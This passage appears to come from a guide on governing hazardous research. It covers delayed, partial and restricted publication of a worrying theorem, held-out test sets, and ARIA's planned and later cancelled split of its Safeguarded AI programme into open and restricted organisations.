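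Restricted access could let a few chosen experts check the full proof. It would work badly as a long-term arrangement, because readers cannot unlearn what they have read. If a mathematician reads the theorem under a confidentiality agreement and proves something similar two years later, the custodian may suspect a breach, and the mathematician will have trouble proving otherwise. People already working on the subject would therefore have good reason to refuse to read it, though they are the most likely to find a mistake.

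A fixed delay followed by full publication is therefore the best choice for most theorems that need protection. Partial and restricted release are more useful for accompanying material, such as experiments, software and data.

### Releasing the invented project

Suppose the engineer's tests find only a moderate saving in small networks, and the authors decide to publish the theorem. They can still withhold the engineer's detailed results on how to arrange the training data, because another team would need time and computing power to reproduce them. The paper should report that the experiment took place and that the authors have withheld the details. Disclosing the omission will attract some attention, but it lets readers judge the paper properly.

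The authors should ask, as the *Science* authors did, how much those results would add for someone who has already read the theorem. If a competent engineer could rediscover the best arrangement in a week, the authors should publish it and save others the work. If it would take six months and a large computer, they have better grounds for withholding it. They could reconsider the decision every six months, and should check the export status of anything they withhold.

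If the authors instead vote to hold the theorem for six months, they can publish a hash on the first day and have the weaker theorem ready to publish at the end of that period, in case a majority votes to renew the hold. Publishing the weaker theorem earlier would reveal much of what the hold is meant to protect.

The engineer could split the code library into two versions. Partnership on AI observes that code for training a model on one graphics processor carries much less risk than code that runs easily on hundreds. The released version would examine one saved network at a time, which is enough for other researchers to check the method and for a safety team to inspect a finished model. The version that measures a network continually during large-scale training, which is the one the nonprofit's researcher would worry about, would stay private for a while. A good engineer could probably write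 something similar within a few weeks, so the split is worth making only if it takes little effort.

The nonprofit could also run the full library as a service and limit how often anyone uses it. Developers would then have to send their networks to the nonprofit, and few companies would upload the weights of a valuable model. The service might suit academics with small networks, but for companies the nonprofit would have to choose between sharing the code and withholding it.

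The test cases suit partial release best, because there are many of them. Suppose the team has 60 networks, publishes 40 and keeps 20 in reserve, splitting them at random so that the two sets are about equally difficult. A developer then adapts the library and reports that the new version gives the right answer on 90% of the public networks. If it is right on only 12 of the 20 in reserve, the developer has almost certainly tuned it to the public set. A tool that was right 90% of the time would score 12 or lower only about once in 2,400 tests.

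With only five networks in reserve, the same success rate would mean three correct answers. A tool that was right 90% of the time would score three or fewer about 8% of the time, so the team could not be confident that anything was wrong. It should therefore hold back enough networks to make the comparison useful, but no more, because outsiders can't study the ones it keeps.

If the nonprofit runs the reserve tests for developers, it should limit the number of attempts, because developers can learn a little about the hidden set from each score. The university authors would keep their access and their right to publish the results. Once the team has built a replacement set, it should publish the old networks with their designers' names. Until then, a short written agreement should name the person who decides on requests, the budget for that person's time and the organisation that takes over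 if the nonprofit closes.

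## Moving restricted work out of the university

A team that withholds a paper, a dataset or a few test networks can remain one project. A team that expects to produce restricted work for years can instead keep its open work at the university and move the restricted work to a separate organisation. This is a last resort, because the new organisation needs its own board, staff, security and money, and researchers on the two sides will usually still depend on each other's results.

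The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, planned a split of this kind for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. It cancelled the restricted half in 2025, before choosing anyone to run it, so nobody knows whether the split would have worked. The plan can still help a smaller project because ARIA wrote down licence terms, governance conditions and a timetable for both halves.

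### One programme with two sets of rules

ARIA wanted to get useful work from AI systems too powerful to trust. People would write a mathematical model of something like a power grid and set a limit on the acceptable probability of harm. A powerful AI system would then train a controller for the grid and produce a proof certificate showing that the controller stays within the limit. A simple program could check the certificate.

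*Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding plan by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set separate intellectual property rules for each part of this work. One strand would develop mathematical languages, proof-checking software and tools for writing models. Dalrymple wanted this strand to be public by default so that ideas would spread quickly. He also hoped that rival parties would eventually use the same tools to check that one another's AI systems complied with international rules, which would be harder if several owners held rights in the tools.

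The machine-learning strand would adapt the most advanced AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers. Dalrymple expected success to make AI less prone to accidents but considerably easier to misuse, presumably because a method for meeting any specification could also meet a harmful one. Staff would therefore work in a secure environment, with strict nondisclosure agreements and rules about their devices, and would have to protect most of their concrete algorithmic ideas as well as the model weights. A third strand, on applications, could treat its results as ordinary commercial property.

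| | Theory and software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Money on offer | Up to £3.5m for the first year of theory; £14.2m for software | £18m for one organisation |
| Could a university host it? | Yes | Only through a separate nonprofit |
| Text | Creative Commons Attribution (CC-BY) | Applicants propose terms |
| Code | MIT and Apache 2.0, at the user's choice | Applicants propose terms |
| Patents | Only with a non-aggression pledge | Applicants propose terms |
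| Publication | Public by default | Much of it not public by default |
| Outcome | Continued with more money | Cancelled before any award |

This plan divides the work by type of product. Designing a modelling language is open work and training a model to use it is restricted, so researchers could usually tell before they started which rules applied. The invented project is harder to divide because the same theorem is both the safety result and the possible hazard.

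### Licences for the open half

ARIA reused the plan's main title for its calls for proposals. The theory call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024), was open to universities, charities, companies and individuals. Researchers had to publish everything except software under CC-BY, and release software under both the MIT licence and Apache 2.0 so that users could choose either. Anyone who patented an invention also had to make a non-aggression pledge, which is usually a promise not to sue people for using it unless they sue first. The pledge is most valuable to users who choose the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents.

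ARIA made no exception for a theorem that turned out to be hazardous. The call also set no release deadline, so a team might have been able to withhold a result for six months if its grant agreement allowed it, but permanent secrecy would have conflicted with the licence terms. ARIA expected the dangerous work to happen in the other strand, but a team can't always predict where a dangerous result will appear.

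ARIA also discouraged joint theory proposals from more than one recipient institution, or from groups unlikely to work together about once a week. A university and a nonprofit applying together would probably have had to choose one of them to hold the grant.

ARIA's February 2025 software call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), used the same licence terms. ARIA considered openness critical to giving the people affected by AI systems good reason to trust the tools. Rivals would also have little reason to rely on a proof checker they could not inspect.

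### A new nonprofit for the restricted half

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning strand to a single nonprofit in Britain. It told potential founders in its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) that much of the research would "not be public by default". In April 2025, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams in its first full call for this strand, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The teams would spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. Anyone could then compete for the £18 million award, which would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

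Universities could not host the work directly. ARIA's final call, *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), explains why in a footnote: "we don't expect them to meet our desiderata for robust organisational governance and security". ARIA excluded for-profit companies for the same reason, so academic openness was not its only objection.

The footnote doesn't list the failings ARIA had in mind, but a few are easy to guess. ARIA wanted a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity. A university's governing body also has to think about students, buildings and staff pay. Stanford says it is not set up to maintain confidentiality, and most British universities must answer public records requests. An individual university might have solved these problems with a secure laboratory and a separate committee, but ARIA did not invite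 any to try.

A university could still take part by creating an affiliated nonprofit, alone or with partners. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples, both of which universities helped to found. The nonprofit had to have its own board and legal structure, but it could share a university's name, take its money, license its technology and, apparently, share its staff. Shared staff would make a separate board less effective, because professors who work for both organisations would carry knowledge between them.

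Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, a fifth of ARIA's award. These promises could be conditional on winning the award. ARIA wanted the organisation to become independent of it and to have money for costs outside the research. With the minimum outside funding, ARIA would still have provided £18 million of £21.6 million, or 83%. A board in that position would find it hard to refuse a request from ARIA, even with full legal control over what the organisation released.

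ARIA allowed up to 40 pages of each application for questions about the organisation and only ten for technical questions. Some of them would be useful to any team considering a split:

- How will the organisation decide whether to patent an invention or keep it as a trade secret?
- When will it release an invention openly in the public interest?
- Which parts of its work need the most protection?
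- How will it stop a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence from separating the technology from the mission?
- How will it choose and replace board members, and what will give them a reason to do the job properly?

Trade secrecy suits hazardous work better than patents, which require publication. The law protects a trade secret for as long as its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret, but the owner has no claim against someone who discovers the same thing independently. Dalrymple's original plan favoured trade secrets for most patentable inventions in this strand. By 2025 ARIA had dropped that preference and was asking applicants to propose their own approach. It allowed them to publish their answers about governance and reserved the right to share the general ideas with competing teams.

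The organisation also needed a sound process for deciding whether to release papers, weights or access to its models. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple put the group that would design this process inside the machine-learning strand. ARIA later moved the group to the open side and gave it the job of red-teaming the restricted organisation's release decisions, or looking for ways they could go wrong. This was a clear improvement, since insiders who have spent two years on a secret project are poorly placed to judge their own caution. But ARIA did not say whether the outsiders, who would have tested the decision process, would also see the material being considered for release.

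### Where the halves would have met

The two strands could not have worked separately. The open software teams had to build an interface through which the restricted AI systems could submit proofs and receive the reasons for any failures. ARIA planned to judge the software partly by how well it met the machine-learning team's requirements.

The strands were closely connected in the timetable in ARIA's June 2025 call. The restricted organisation would approve the initial software requirements by May 2026. The theorists would give the software teams a complete specification of their language in September 2026, and the software teams would finish in August or September 2027. The restricted organisation would then take over maintenance of the open code.

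Written requirements can reveal restricted findings. Suppose the restricted team found that its training method worked only if the checker could compare thousands of nearly identical networks at once. It would have to ask the software teams for that feature, and anyone reading the public code could see it. A competitor would not learn the whole method from this, but might guess where to look. The restricted team could hide its interest by also requesting several features it didn't need, but this would make extra work for the software teams.

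A practical advantage of the maintenance plan was that the restricted organisation would use the software every day and employ engineers who understood it, whereas university researchers often move on when a grant ends. The licences would also give the public some protection, because anyone could copy the last version and continue developing it if the organisation neglected the code or took it in a bad direction.

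But whoever maintains software decides which errors to fix first and which contributions to accept. An engineer under a nondisclosure agreement might reject a contribution because it resembled a secret method, without being able to tell the contributor why. The programme was also due to end in December 2027, three or four months after the handover. By then the organisation would need new funding for its own research, and maintaining free software might not be a priority. It would have been safer to give maintenance to a university group or an independent foundation, with the restricted organisation as a paying user.

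The other connection between the restricted work and the open programme was personal contact. ARIA expected theorists to teach the machine-learning team about their work and planned to bring researchers from the whole programme together about once a quarter. It also planned twice-yearly surveys of everyone it funded in the theory strand, partly to find out whether colleagues considered a team collaborative. These are sensible ways to run an open programme, but they would have put someone on the restricted side in regular conversation with friendly experts who had a professional reason to ask good questions.

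### Why ARIA cancelled it

ARIA announced the change on 28 November 2025 in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple. He said the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the machine-learning strand was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, so paying a dedicated team to develop them was worth much less.

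In April, ARIA warned applicants that it might not fund any of them. Close to the application deadline of 1 October, Dalrymple told colleagues they would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. The *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the strand as "cancelled as part of a strategic pivot".

Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, is the new founding document. In it she explained that the £18 million had gone to the open tools instead. She also thought that timely international agreement on the original approach had become less likely. About the applications strand, ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that events disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

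ARIA's cancellation illustrates a risk that smaller projects also face. A restricted organisation takes a year or more to plan and set up, and it protects very little if other people release something equivalent in the meantime. ARIA first asked for expressions of interest in August 2024 and gave up about 14 months later. The cancellation is not evidence that a split fails, because Dalrymple did not blame the governance conditions or the security requirements, and no restricted organisation existed that could have leaked anything.

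The open half also turned out to have a use that would worry some alignment researchers. Dalrymple wants leading AI companies to use the open tools to train the next generation of models in formal reasoning. He thinks this is good for everyone, because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. The nonprofit's researcher in the invented project might call it a contribution to AI capabilities, and restricting only the machine-learning work would not have prevented it.

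The cancellation left the open code without its intended maintainer. Ammann says the questions she is still trying to answer include how the code will be maintained, documented and governed after the programme ends.

### When a split is worth the cost

A single worrying theorem doesn't justify a new organisation, since the authors can hold it for a fixed period and then publish. A split makes more sense if most of these statements are true:

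- The restricted work will continue for at least two or three years.
- The partners can say in advance which kinds of work are restricted, without having to argue about each result.
- The open half would be worth doing even if the restricted half closed, and a student could complete a thesis in it.
- The restricted material would be expensive for an outsider to rebuild, as a large trained model is.
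- No other group seems likely to release the same thing soon.
- At least two funders will pay for the restricted half.

The third statement also matters for university policy, because under a secrecy test like Stanford's, a project has not really separated its restricted work if members of the university group still need that work to participate fully in the research.

Administration also takes a larger share of a small nonprofit's budget. Suppose accounts, legal advice and a part-time security engineer cost £150,000 a year. A nonprofit with two researchers on £75,000 each would spend as much on administration as on their salaries. For an organisation with £9 million a year, the annual average of ARIA's award, the same costs would be under 2% of the budget, although the larger organisation would need far stronger security.

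One advantage of the invented project is that the nonprofit already exists. Suppose the engineer's tests show a large reduction in computing that grows with network size, and the nonprofit wants to spend two more years finding out which arrangements of data produce dangerous abilities and how an outsider could detect their use. This work could reasonably move to the nonprofit, and the university's sponsored research agreement should no longer include it.

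The theorem should stay at the university, because all five authors know it and moving the project's files to another building would not change that. They can still withhold it for six months under their existing arrangements. The library for examining one network at a time and the public test cases can also stay.

The researcher and the engineer would move to the restricted work, and the professor and the student would stay on the open side. The nonprofit might expect the postdoc to move too, since it pays her salary. If she moved, she would lose two years of publications, and her visa might not allow the change of employer. Export controls could also apply to anything new that the nonprofit showed her. The nonprofit should pay for the rest of her university contract and let her decide whether to move.

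If the professor wants to advise the restricted project, she should first get the university's written agreement about who will own any inventions she makes while working on it. Taking an unpaid leave of absence might separate this work from her university job more clearly than advising one day a week, but the university's patent policy may still apply during leave.

### How the two sides leak into each other

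A nondisclosure agreement can stop an engineer from emailing a file, but it is much less effective at keeping restricted results out of ordinary advice. Suppose the restricted tests show that the quantity in the theorem predicts jumps badly in very large networks. The student, who doesn't know this, plans to spend a year proving a sharper version of the theorem. The engineer can either tell the student that it isn't worth the trouble, which reveals a restricted result, or say nothing and risk letting the student waste the year.

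A professor who worked on both sides would risk revealing restricted work at every supervision meeting. Even if she never mentioned it, students could learn something from her enthusiasm for one idea and lack of interest in another. So nobody should work on both sides of the same topic at once. Someone who leaves the restricted side should also wait, perhaps six months, before supervising students on a closely related problem. They will still remember the restricted work, but the delay gives the nonprofit time to decide whether to release it.

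The partners should also agree on what they may share openly with each other. The nonprofit can use the university's published papers and code like anyone else. It should share its own restricted results with the university only after a release review, with a short written record of who approved them. Errors in published work should be an exception to this review. If the restricted team discovers that a published theorem is false, it should tell the authors promptly, even if it cannot explain how it found out. Otherwise the university would be teaching a mistake that its partner had caught.

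Some failures are less visible than a leak. The restricted side may offer higher salaries and larger computers, attract the best people and leave the university with a project that nobody senior has time for. The open side may also start to avoid any question that might be restricted, although nobody has asked it to. Outsiders cannot judge whether the restricted research is any good, which was also the difficulty with MIRI's undisclosed work. The nonprofit should pay two or three independent experts to review this research every year, and its board should see their reports unedited by staff.

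A restricted organisation can also run out of money, and somebody may then want to buy its secrets. ARIA's question about spin-offs and exclusive licences covers part of this risk. A small nonprofit should name a successor that has agreed in writing to keep the same release rules. If it can't find one, it should decide while it is still solvent which material to publish and which to delete.
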